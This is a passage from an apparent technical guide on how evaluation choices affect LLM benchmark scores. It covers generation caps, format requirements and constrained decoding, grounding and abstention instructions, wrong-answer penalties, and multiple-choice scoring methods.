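### Replies that run into the generation cap

A wording that encourages reasoning also needs a generation cap high enough for the model to finish. Verma's scores for Qwen3-8B at caps of 8 and 1,024 tokens come from a longer series of runs that varied only the cap, using the 1,319 GSM8K test questions.

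| Generation cap (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Replies that reached the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 41 percent of the replies ended on their own, but 52 percent were scored as correct, so at least a tenth of all replies were cut short and still passed. Some had presumably stated the answer already and were checking it when they reached the limit. In others, the extractor may have picked up a number from the working that happened to equal the reference answer.

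The score at 256 tokens is more likely to mislead than the score at 8 because it looks like a plausible result for a mediocre model. The share of replies that reach the cap reveals the problem. Verma recommends raising the cap on a separate set of questions until that share is near zero and accuracy stops rising, then reporting both figures.

The right token cap depends on the model and its mode. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B reasons in a separate block before the visible answer. With a total cap of 256 tokens, this reasoning used up the whole allowance, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. Even very high caps can be too low for some models. Ariel and colleagues allowed eight models with a thinking mode 30,720 tokens, and one of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, still reached the limit on 42 percent of GSM8K questions.

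Asking the model to be brief does not replace a token cap. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its thinking to 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and it used an average of 433, 667 and 735, respectively. Accuracy stayed between 89 and 92 percent. The length seemed to depend more on the problem than on the number in the prompt.

### Does a required format lower accuracy?

The format tax is a model's accuracy with free-form answers minus its accuracy when the prompt requires a structured format. A format can look harmful when the model solved the problem but didn't put its answer in the required box, or would have solved it with a higher limit on response length. Researchers disagree about whether a required format also makes models reason worse.

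Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, brought the question to wide attention. They used simple formats, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer, to isolate the effect of structure. According to Fan's summary, instructions to use JSON, XML or YAML reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter requirements reduced it more.

A format can reach the model through the prompt, through the decoder or through both. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. At each step, the program sets the probability of each invalid token to zero and rescales the rest:

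**p(token, constrained) ∝ p(token) × [1 if the token is valid, 0 if not]**

If the format requires an opening brace and the model was about to write "First", the program rules out "First" and makes the model start with the brace. This guarantees valid syntax at each step, but it can push the model into a continuation to which it assigned a low probability, because the program does not check whether a good answer can still follow.

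*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two causes by giving ten models the same tasks with no required format, with a format requested in the prompt, and with the same request plus constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a typesetting language. The table shows accuracy averaged over MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with thinking modes off. The first six models are open-weight.

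| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change with request | Change with request and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
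| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues attribute an average loss of 3.9 points to the format request and 1.6 points to constrained decoding. They found a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the request alone was enough to produce it. Constrained decoding raised the share of replies in valid format from 56 to 92 percent without improving accuracy, which suggests that malformed output was not the only reason the models lost marks.

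The request often shortened the visible reasoning, and about 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the free-form replies to the same questions. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40 percent of the time when it changed most, whether the reply got shorter or longer. Some of these reversals would have happened without the request, because the researchers drew only one random sample per question in each condition. But the pattern fits the results for direct answers, where less written reasoning meant lower accuracy.

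Requesting a format did not hurt three of the four closed models. On ZebraLogic, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better with a required format, apparently because the template led them to work through the clues more carefully. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that four models from three companies are too few to show that format requests don't hurt closed models in general.

### Long schemas and models near their limit

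Fan argues that requiring a format lowers accuracy when a model has little capacity to spare. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by at most 4 points. On MATH-Hard, some models lost far more. To separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions' length, Fan wrote a detailed prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as the JSON prompt but did not specify a format.

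| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The detailed instructions alone lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON requirement lowered it by another 28. Lee and colleagues tested the same model with JSON on MATH-500 and found a gain of about 1 point. The difference in schemas probably explains much of this disagreement. Lee's schema was simple, while the JSON prompt in Fan ran to 1,774 characters and required the model to restate the problem, estimate its difficulty, list potential pitfalls, describe an alternative method and verify every step. Many of these fields do not help to solve the problem.

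Fan's experiment with shorter schemas supports this reading. With one reasoning field and one answer field, Haiku scored 90.3 percent, compared with 86.0 for the step-by-step prompt in the same batch. It scored 86.0 with a medium schema and 55.3 with the long one. GPT-4o-mini lost almost nothing with the two-field schema but scored about 12 points lower with the medium one. Most benchmarks need only one number or letter, so the two-field result is more relevant to them.

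Truncation accounts for most of Haiku's loss. With a 2,048-token cap, 49 percent of its long JSON replies reached the limit, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the cap to 8,192 tokens lifted accuracy from 52.5 to 84.0 percent, less than 5 points below the step-by-step result. GPT-4o-mini never reached the cap, and raising it left accuracy at about 36 percent. Its loss must therefore have another cause, such as competition between solving the problem and filling in the fields.

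Samples of 100 questions are large enough to detect a loss of 28 points but not to measure small losses. For a single accuracy near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Fan used the same questions in every condition, which makes the differences between conditions more reliable than the single accuracies. However, the intervals published for MATH-Hard reflect repeated runs on the same 100 questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from choosing those questions.

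Sonnet's score with the long schema also failed to replicate. It was 93 percent in the original test of schema length, but 60 and 63 percent in later runs. Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, and Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service. That may be right, but the drop is as large as the losses in the weaker models, and it undermines the claim that a long schema doesn't lower Sonnet's score.

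Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent with JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). A model that solves 96 percent of the problems is hardly near its limit, and Fan's own rule of thumb is that structured output is safe when accuracy exceeds 90 percent. The general pattern has better support, since across the four main models and four harder benchmarks, format losses were larger where a model's accuracy on the other benchmarks was lower.

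### The case against the decoder

Verma reaches the opposite conclusion from Lee and colleagues and blames the decoder. Verma tested three models on 200 GSM8K questions, using five random seeds and with thinking turned off.

| Model | Free-form | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9 | 80.5 | 55.2 |

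Requesting the format raised accuracy for two of the models, and enforcing it with the decoder lowered accuracy for all three. But Qwen3-8B's loss is only two or three questions out of 200, and Verma calls gpt-oss-20b's result under enforcement noisy. The main evidence against the decoder is therefore Llama's loss of 25 points.

Differences in the tasks and formats probably explain part of the disagreement. Fan's small effects on GSM8K suggest that a format request can do little harm on that benchmark. Verma also tested only JSON, for which constrained decoding seems to lower scores more on mathematics than on average. When Lee and colleagues tested JSON on MATH-500, the request lowered the six open-weight models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and the constraint lowered them by a further 4.3. The request still had the larger effect, but the two effects were much closer in size than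 in the overall averages.

Scoring could also have hidden any harm from asking for JSON. Two models scored higher with JSON than with free-form answers. JSON may have helped them reason, or the extractor may have missed correct answers more often in free text than in a labelled field.

The schema could matter too, although Verma's chapter does not print it. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field would have prevented any visible reasoning, but this one must have left Qwen3-8B some room to reason. The model scored 93.9 percent with enforcement, whereas it scored only 26 percent on GSM8K when Ariel and colleagues forced it to answer at once. Llama may have reasoned poorly within the same schema.

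The loss of accuracy from enforcing an output format can be specific to one model and one grammar. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. It lost no accuracy with enforced JSON. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same XML prompt and grammar that reduced GPT-5.4 nano to 29.5 percent. Enforcing a format can therefore lower a particular model's accuracy more than requesting it does, even if the request has the larger effect on average.

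Verma's first run also produced a false format effect. Qwen3-8B scored 27.2 percent with free-form answers because its thinking mode was still on and its replies hit the cap. Verma noticed that the model normally scores about 92 percent and repeated the test with thinking off. An error that produced a more plausible score could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other studies suggest that the effect varies and is not always negative. Schall and de Melo compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models often did worse with it on text-generation tasks.

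Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to isolate the effect of the format. By Fan's account, they found no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. This is a reason not to blame the format for every drop in accuracy, but failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none. Lee and colleagues also found no significant effect in 68 of 144 comparisons on open-weight models, but 72 of the other 76 showed significant losses.

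### How scoring can inflate the tax

A scoring program that reads free-form answers better than structured ones will report a format tax even if the model solves the same problems in both formats. Lee and colleagues found this on MATH-500, where answers include fractions and algebraic expressions. Their scoring rules rejected "10%" where the reference was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". They therefore had a language model compare each reply with the reference answer, which reduced the average tax from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

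They also published counts of the replies that each scorer accepted from all ten models, without constrained decoding. These counts give the following accuracies and losses:

| Format | Accuracy by rules (%) | Accuracy by judge (%) | Loss by rules | Loss by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 80.3 | 83.5 | – | – |
| JSON | 74.4 | 78.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| XML | 74.8 | 79.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Markdown | 71.9 | 82.3 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
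| LaTeX | 73.9 | 79.6 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

Markdown was the most harmful format when the rules scored the answers and the least harmful when the judge did. If the judge was right, the rules accepted 96 percent of the correct free-form answers but only 87 percent of the correct Markdown ones, so r depended on the format. Using the judge removed most of the apparent loss for Markdown and a smaller part for JSON.

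Scoring errors do not explain all of the accuracy lost under format instructions. Most of the open-weight models also lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, where answers are option letters that Lee and colleagues could extract reliably without a judge.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the loss comes from reasoning and formatting at the same time, separating the two should reduce it. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the model only the task in one call, then asking it to put its answer into the required format in a second. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons, with an average gain of 6.8 points, and significantly reduced it in two. Adding examples or a fuller description of the format to a single prompt left most of the loss in place.

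Qwen3-32B's structured replies scored 6 to 7 points below its free-form ones on the three reasoning benchmarks when produced in a single call, but 1 to 2 points above when produced in two. With two calls, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points above its free-form score on GPQA-Diamond. Reformatting a correct answer should not make a model more accurate, so the second call probably did something else too, perhaps putting answers the extractor had missed into a readable form or letting the model settle on an option.

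Thinking modes provide a similar separation within one call, because the model finishes reasoning before it begins the structured reply. Turning thinking on significantly raised scores in 43 of the 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but significantly lowered them in 11. With thinking on, no open-weight model scored more than about 3 points lower with the structured format than with free-form answers on any of the three benchmarks. The format still lowered scores on a separate test of writing quality, even with thinking on.

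Fan tested a prompt that asked for a free-form solution followed by JSON in the same reply. The recovery column gives the share of lost accuracy that this order restored.

| Model | Step by step | Long JSON schema | Reasoning first, then JSON | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0 | 54.3 | 82.0 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6 | 37.4 | 56.7 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 42.0 | 58.3 | Over 100% |

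The prompt that put reasoning first also used a much shorter schema, with three main fields. In Fan's separate test of schema length, Haiku scored 86 percent with a medium schema and no free reasoning beforehand, compared with 82 percent with the reasoning-first prompt. The shorter schema might therefore account for Haiku's whole recovery. Putting reasoning first may have helped GPT-4o-mini further, since it scored 47 percent with the medium schema alone.

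Lee and colleagues provide the stronger evidence for separating the steps, because they tested the same formats with one call and with two. However, a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the model may change its answer while copying it. For a benchmark that needs only a number or a letter, the model can instead reason in free text and put the answer on a marked last line, which uses fewer tokens. If the output has to be JSON, the reasoning field should come before the answer field, since otherwise the model generates its answer before any visible reasoning.

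## Instructions to answer only from the material supplied

A grounding instruction can change which answer is correct, as in the earlier example of the town's population. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) distinguishes a factual answer, which is true of the world, from a grounded answer, which follows from the text in the prompt. It studies grounding separately, using passages generated to contradict well-known facts. If a passage implies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, "Rome" is the grounded answer and "Paris" is the factual one.

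Other kinds of material raise the same problem, as these invented examples show.

| Material | Instruction | Answer from general knowledge | Answer from the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "Use only the text below" | The town's current population | The population given in the text |
| Table | "Use only the table" | Sales in all regions | The sum of the regions listed |
| Chart | "Read the value from the chart" | The published figure, 4.73 | About 4.7 |
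| Image | "Base the answer on the image" | Bananas are yellow | These bananas are green |
| Video | "Use only the clip" | The final score of the match | The score when the clip ends |
| Any of these | "If it is not stated, say so" | A likely answer | "Not stated" |

If the reference answer is a town's outdated figure of 41,000, a model without a grounding instruction may reasonably reply "43,000" and score 0. If the prompt includes "Use only the text below", the model replies "41,000" and scores 1.

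Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 passages are outdated in this way, and that the model understands all of them. Without the instruction, it gives its own figure for 10 of the 20; with the instruction, it does so for only 2. Its accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent, although its reading comprehension hasn't improved. If the reference answers followed current facts instead, the same replies would lower its accuracy from 90 to 82 percent. An author can avoid the ambiguity by asking "What population does the passage give?", which has the same answer with or without the instruction.

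### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

A few words in a question can determine whether the correct answer is the one in the supplied passage or the one the model learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives an example in which the passage names David Nutter as the director of a film, but the model's learned answer is Gus Trikonis. The correct answer is Nutter if the question begins "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it begins "Based on your own knowledge".

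Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, measured how much such words help. They took questions and passages from Natural Questions, a reading benchmark, and replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. They kept only questions that the model could answer correctly from memory, so every passage contradicted the answer it remembered. In one prompt, they added "based on the given text" to the question. In another, they instructed the model to read the passage, presented the passage as a statement by someone called Bob, and reworded the question to ask for Bob's opinion.

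| Model and prompt | Reply contains the passage's answer (%) | Reply contains the remembered answer (%) | Exact match with the passage's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no instruction | 59.0 | 32.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-3.5, "based on the given text" | 71.9 | 14.4 | 29.6 |
| GPT-3.5, instruction and Bob's opinion | 79.1 | 7.9 | 48.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, no instruction | 50.8 | 40.9 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, "based on the given text" | 66.2 | 23.8 | 4.7 |

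The added phrase made both models follow the passage more often. For GPT-3.5 it also changed the form of the reply, since exact match rose by 23 points while the share of replies containing the right name rose by only 13. The effect on form is clearer with the original passages, which contained no conflict. There, the combined prompt lowered the share of replies containing the correct answer from 92.1 to 90.5 percent but raised exact match from 11.1 to 57.2 percent. An evaluator who looked only at exact match would wrongly report a 46-point gain in accuracy.

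Newer models still mix what a passage says with what they remember, even when told to use only one. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) instructed models to answer multiple-choice questions strictly from a passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's beliefs than when it agreed with them. Models also often failed to follow the opposite instruction, to ignore the passage and rely on memory. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. The study did not test models without an instruction, so these figures show how far models fall short of following one, but not how much it helps.

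Stronger wording does not reliably raise scores. Sun and colleagues compared "Try to answer based on", "Answer the question based only on" and "You MUST strictly and exclusively use". Across all their tasks, including those that called for the model's own knowledge, Mistral-7B averaged 45.7, 46.5 and 49.5 percent respectively, while OLMo2-7B averaged 45.2, 44.5 and 30.8 percent. On the tasks that had to be answered from the passage, Mistral-7B averaged 56.0, 57.9 and 56.1 percent, so its overall gain came from the other tasks.

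The same conflict can affect a model used as a grader. In one case, the passage recommended motor oil for toothache. A reply repeated this advice and agreed with the reference answer, but GPT-4o rejected it because the advice was dangerous.

The FACTS Grounding benchmark applies grounding instructions to long replies. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes 1,719 prompts, half of them private, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. A typical instruction is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Language models judge whether each reply is consistent with the document, and a separate filter removes ineligible replies, since a model could otherwise stay consistent by saying very little. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version kept the prompts but updated the judges, so a difference in scores between the two versions may come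 from the grading. The benchmark does not measure the effect of removing the grounding instructions.

### When the passage does not contain the answer

In 2018, SQuAD 2.0 extended an existing reading benchmark with questions that the passage could not answer, so models had to recognise when to abstain from answering. Zhou and colleagues thought its questions relied too much on confusion for their purpose, so they adapted 113 questions about recent news, 50 of which the supplied documents did not answer. Each question had an "I don't know" option. Adding "based on the given text" raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 30.6 to 65.3 percent, and it still got every answerable question right. The same phrase raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the unanswerable questions only from 14.3 to 16.3 percent. Giving Llama three solved examples, even without the phrase, raised its accuracy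 on those questions to 69.4 percent but lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 88.7 to 56.5 percent.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, shows that whether an instruction seems to help depends on the reference answer. It has 959 questions, each with "Insufficient information" as the fifth option. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, with a passage that gives the correct figure, the true figure for 2016, or the 2016 figure falsely dated 2015. Six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions with and without an instruction to use only applicable passages, not to correct them from outside knowledge, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict.

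| Passage supplied | Correct response under the instruction | Given without the instruction (%) | Given with the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True answer | 98.7 | 91.3 |
| True, but about another time, place or entity | Abstain | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| False | Answer in the passage | 75.4 | 69.4 |
| Correct, plus one about another time, place or entity | True answer | 98.8 | 93.8 |
| Correct, plus a false one | Abstain | 1.7 | 44.5 |

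All rows except the first include only questions that the model could answer without a passage. When the passage concerned another time, place or entity, adding the instruction reduced the share of true answers from 56.8 to 7.0 percent. Benchmark scores would therefore fall by 50 points if only the true answer were accepted, but rise by 66 if abstention were accepted.

The instruction also lowered scores by 7 points when the passage was correct and sufficient. The researchers took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so unreadable replies cannot explain the drop. The instruction combined several requirements, and the test does not show which of them caused it.

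Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, isolated the effect of permission to abstain more closely. Setiawan told three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to answer only from the supplied passages, with or without a rule to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. With the rule, the models answered at most 1 percent of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B still answered fewer than 4 percent, but Phi-4-mini answered 26.7 percent on Natural Questions.

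Even when the passages contained the answer, the rule reduced the share of questions that the models answered from 91.7 to 79.3 percent. Of the 378 answers that became abstentions, 54 percent had been wrong and 46 percent correct.

When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, the models answered 58.2 percent of the questions without the rule and still answered 41.6 percent with it. Setiawan counts every such answer as a failure. Under Wang and colleagues' instruction, however, a model given only a false passage should repeat its claim. This second standard fits a "use only" instruction better, because a model that may not use its own knowledge has little basis for rejecting a fluent passage unless the text contradicts itself or another passage. A benchmark that tests whether models catch false passages should let them use what they know.

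Some models do not always follow a simple instruction to abstain. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of three models on 100 questions with no supporting text. None of the models abstained without an instruction to do so. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 questions and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

### A comparison that changed two things at once

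A model that obeys a grounding instruction can score as if it didn't know the answer. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six commercial models 125 questions, with or without facts from the public database Wikidata. An F1 score from 0 to 1 measured each reply's word overlap with the reference answer. When no facts were supplied, the average score was 0.035 with an instruction to use "only the provided facts" and 0.299 with an instruction to answer to the best of the model's knowledge.

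In an early comparison, Canedo used the restrictive prompt when facts were present and the open one when they were absent. The facts appeared to lower scores by 0.08 on three-step questions and by 0.34 on four-step questions. When Canedo used the restrictive prompt in both conditions, facts raised the three-step score by 0.27. They also raised the four-step score by 0.15, but that could be chance because there were only 12 four-step questions. Canedo retracted the original finding that facts lowered scores.

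The restriction's effect on scores when the facts are correct remained unknown, because the restrictive prompt also required a line beginning with "Answer:", while the comparison prompt let models draw on their own knowledge and set no format. The restriction seemed to lower the score by 0.045 when the extractor could also read free-form replies, and to raise it by 0.039 when the extractor read only the marked line. Both differences were statistically significant and came from the same replies. To measure the effect of a grounding instruction, an evaluator therefore has to keep the format instruction identical in both prompts.

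### Images, video, tables and charts

The available tests on visual questions concern abstention. *Dr. No* (2026) tested a system message that told models not to guess or hallucinate answers about an image. On UNK-VQA, accuracy rose substantially on unanswerable questions but collapsed on answerable ones. Results on a second benchmark, MM-UPD, improved overall, which the researchers attribute more to general caution than to better recognition of unanswerable questions.

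*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) measured the same trade-off in questions about a robot's surroundings. On one set of questions, explicitly prompting the model to consider abstaining raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 28.6 to 75.9 percent. But the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9 to 56.8 percent, and overall accuracy stayed near 60 percent.

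None of these studies tests models with and without an instruction to base the answer only on an image, video, table or chart. The effect of such an instruction is unknown for those materials and can't be inferred from the results for text passages.

### When the prompt demands a number or an option

A prompt may combine "Reply with one number" with "If it is not stated, say so". If the question asks for a town's population in 2024 and the passage gives only an older figure, the correct reply is "Not stated". An extractor that searches for a number will find none, and the scoring program will count the reply as a format failure. If the model instead writes "The passage gives no figure for 2024", an extractor that takes the last number will return 2024 as the answer.

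When a prompt demands a number and offers no way to abstain, the score can hide that the passage lacks the answer. The model may supply 43,000 from memory, for example, and be marked correct if the reference answer happens to be the true figure. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question has the same effect.

Many visual benchmarks specify only the form of the answer. The prompts for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model from 2023, limit the answer to "a single word or phrase", which would allow "unanswerable". VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning with videos of indoor scenes, requires numbers for questions about distances and room sizes. A model that cannot find the object in the video has no valid way to report this as a number.

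The remedy is to give abstention a form the extractor recognises. Wang and colleagues listed it as an answer option. Setiawan required a JSON reply with one field for the decision to answer or abstain and another for the answer, and used constrained decoding to guarantee both fields. For a numeric benchmark, a reserved word such as `ABSTAIN` on the answer line would also work, provided the extractor checks for it before looking for a number. The evaluator can then report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

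### Penalties for wrong answers

Plain accuracy gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. One alternative comes from school examinations. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer to a question with N options costs 1/(N − 1). If the model's chosen answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

**p − (1 − p)/(N − 1) = (Np − 1)/(N − 1)**

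A random guess has p = 1/N and an expected score of zero. Answering is worthwhile only when p exceeds 1/N. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point and the threshold is 25 percent.

That threshold is low. If exactly one of the N options is correct, the most likely option always has a probability of at least 1/N, so a model that judges its chances accurately never gains by abstaining. If no model abstains, the average score equals accuracy after the standard correction for guessing, so the models rank the same as they would by accuracy. Rewarding abstention at higher levels of confidence requires a larger penalty. With a penalty of c points, answering raises the expected score only when p is above c/(1 + c), so a penalty of 3 points sets the threshold at 75 percent.

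*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested the 1/(N − 1) penalty on 31 models, with `ABSTAIN` as a permitted answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranking under the penalty had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by plain accuracy. Rephrasing the plain prompt gave a correlation of 0.93, so the penalty changed the order no more than new wording did. Individual models could still move many places where scores were close, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 12th to 22nd on ARC. Command-R+ abstained most often on all three benchmarks in the study, while GPT models rarely abstained.

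One result suggests that both the penalty and the change of prompt affected scores. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.863 on ARC under plain accuracy and 0.940 with the penalty. A penalty cannot raise the score for a fixed set of answers, so the program must have accepted more of the model's answers as correct under the penalty prompt. The model may have reasoned differently, or the plain prompt may have produced more replies that the extractor could not read.

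*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models kept answering as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, and their average scores fell below zero, especially on hard benchmarks such as GPQA. Adding a sentence that told them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

Whether an abstention rule looks beneficial can also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. In Setiawan's test with supportive passages, the rule removed about 205 wrong answers and 173 correct ones. This lowers plain accuracy, but it would raise a score that deducted more than about 0.84 points for each wrong answer.

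## Reading the choice in a multiple-choice reply

When a prompt lists options, the scoring program has to determine which one the model chose. It can extract the choice from the model's written reply, or it can use option-probability scoring, which skips the reply and compares the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. The two methods often give similar scores, but for some models the scores differ by more than 40 points.

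| Step | Option-probability scoring | Scoring a generated reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the question and options, ending where the letter should come | Send the question, the options and any format instruction |
| 2 | Read the model's probability for each letter at that position | Let the model write until it stops or reaches the generation cap |
| 3 | Take the letter with the highest probability | Search the text for a letter or the text of an option |
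| 4 | Compare it with the reference letter | Compare it with the reference letter, or record a miss |

### Option-probability scoring

Suppose the duck question comes with the options A. $9, B. $18, C. $35 and D. $40, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program looks up the four letters and takes the most probable one:

**choice = argmax P(c | prompt), for c in {A, B, C, D}**

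Here "argmax" means the letter with the highest probability. If the probabilities are 0.10 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.05 each for C and D, the choice is B. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens and does not affect the score.

Some harnesses score the full text of each option instead of its letter. Since an option usually has several tokens, the program adds up their log-probabilities, as *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) sets out:

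**ℓ(option) = Σ log P(token | prompt and the option's earlier tokens)**

Every extra token lowers the sum of an option's token log-probabilities, so the raw sum can favour short options. One correction divides the sum by the number of characters. Another subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the option without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases. If "Rome" has a sum of −2.0 and "Constantinople" has −3.5, the raw sums favour Rome, but the per-character values of −0.50 and −0.25 favour Constantinople. The choice of correction can therefore change the recorded answer even when the model and prompt stay the same.

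Answer letters are normally one token each, so they need no correction for length. But the model has to match its answer to a letter, and a weak model may fail at this even when it could produce the right answer.

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which presents a multiple-choice test of higher mathematics, makes the case for option probabilities. There is no text to search, so the program cannot miss a choice written as "The correct answer is (c)". The scores are also repeatable, whereas sampled replies vary from run to run. (An evaluator can remove most of that variation from generated replies by always taking the most probable token.)

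The method also has a historical reason. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), early models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that evaluators often could not interpret their replies. Ranking the options by probability still gave a usable answer. That reason is much weaker for models trained to follow instructions. Some providers also do not expose the probabilities, so *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, which audits cybersecurity benchmarks, had to leave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of its comparison of the two methods.

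### When the reply does not start with a letter

Option-probability scoring assumes that the letter comes at the position where the program looks for it. A model trained for conversation may instead open with "Sure", a refusal or the first step of its working. For the duck question, it might give a probability of 0.60 to "To", 0.35 to "Janet", 0.02 to A and 0.01 to B. The program would record A as the most probable letter, even though the model was very unlikely to write it there. If allowed to reply in full, the model might work through the problem and choose B.

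Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models MMLU questions with an instruction to "only give a single letter". They measured how often the most probable first letter differed from the choice in the written reply, using a trained classifier to identify that choice.

| Model | Choices that differed (%) | Accuracy from the text (%) | Accuracy from first-letter probabilities (%) |
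|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The models in the table are old, but with models of any age, the two routes can give similar accuracies even when they often disagree on which choice the model made. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the routes disagreed on 15 percent of the questions but differed by less than one point in accuracy, so most of the disagreements must have cancelled out or involved two wrong answers. An evaluator who compares only the averages could conclude that the routes are interchangeable and then make mistakes when analysing individual questions.

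Refusals cause a different error. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written replies scored zero. Option-probability scoring still assigned it a letter for each question. The resulting score may reflect some of what the model has learned, but a user would never have received those answers.

An example in the prompt can also distort the letter probabilities. On a set of opinion questions, Wang and colleagues included a dummy question whose answer line read "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was then C about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. The choices in its written replies were more evenly spread.

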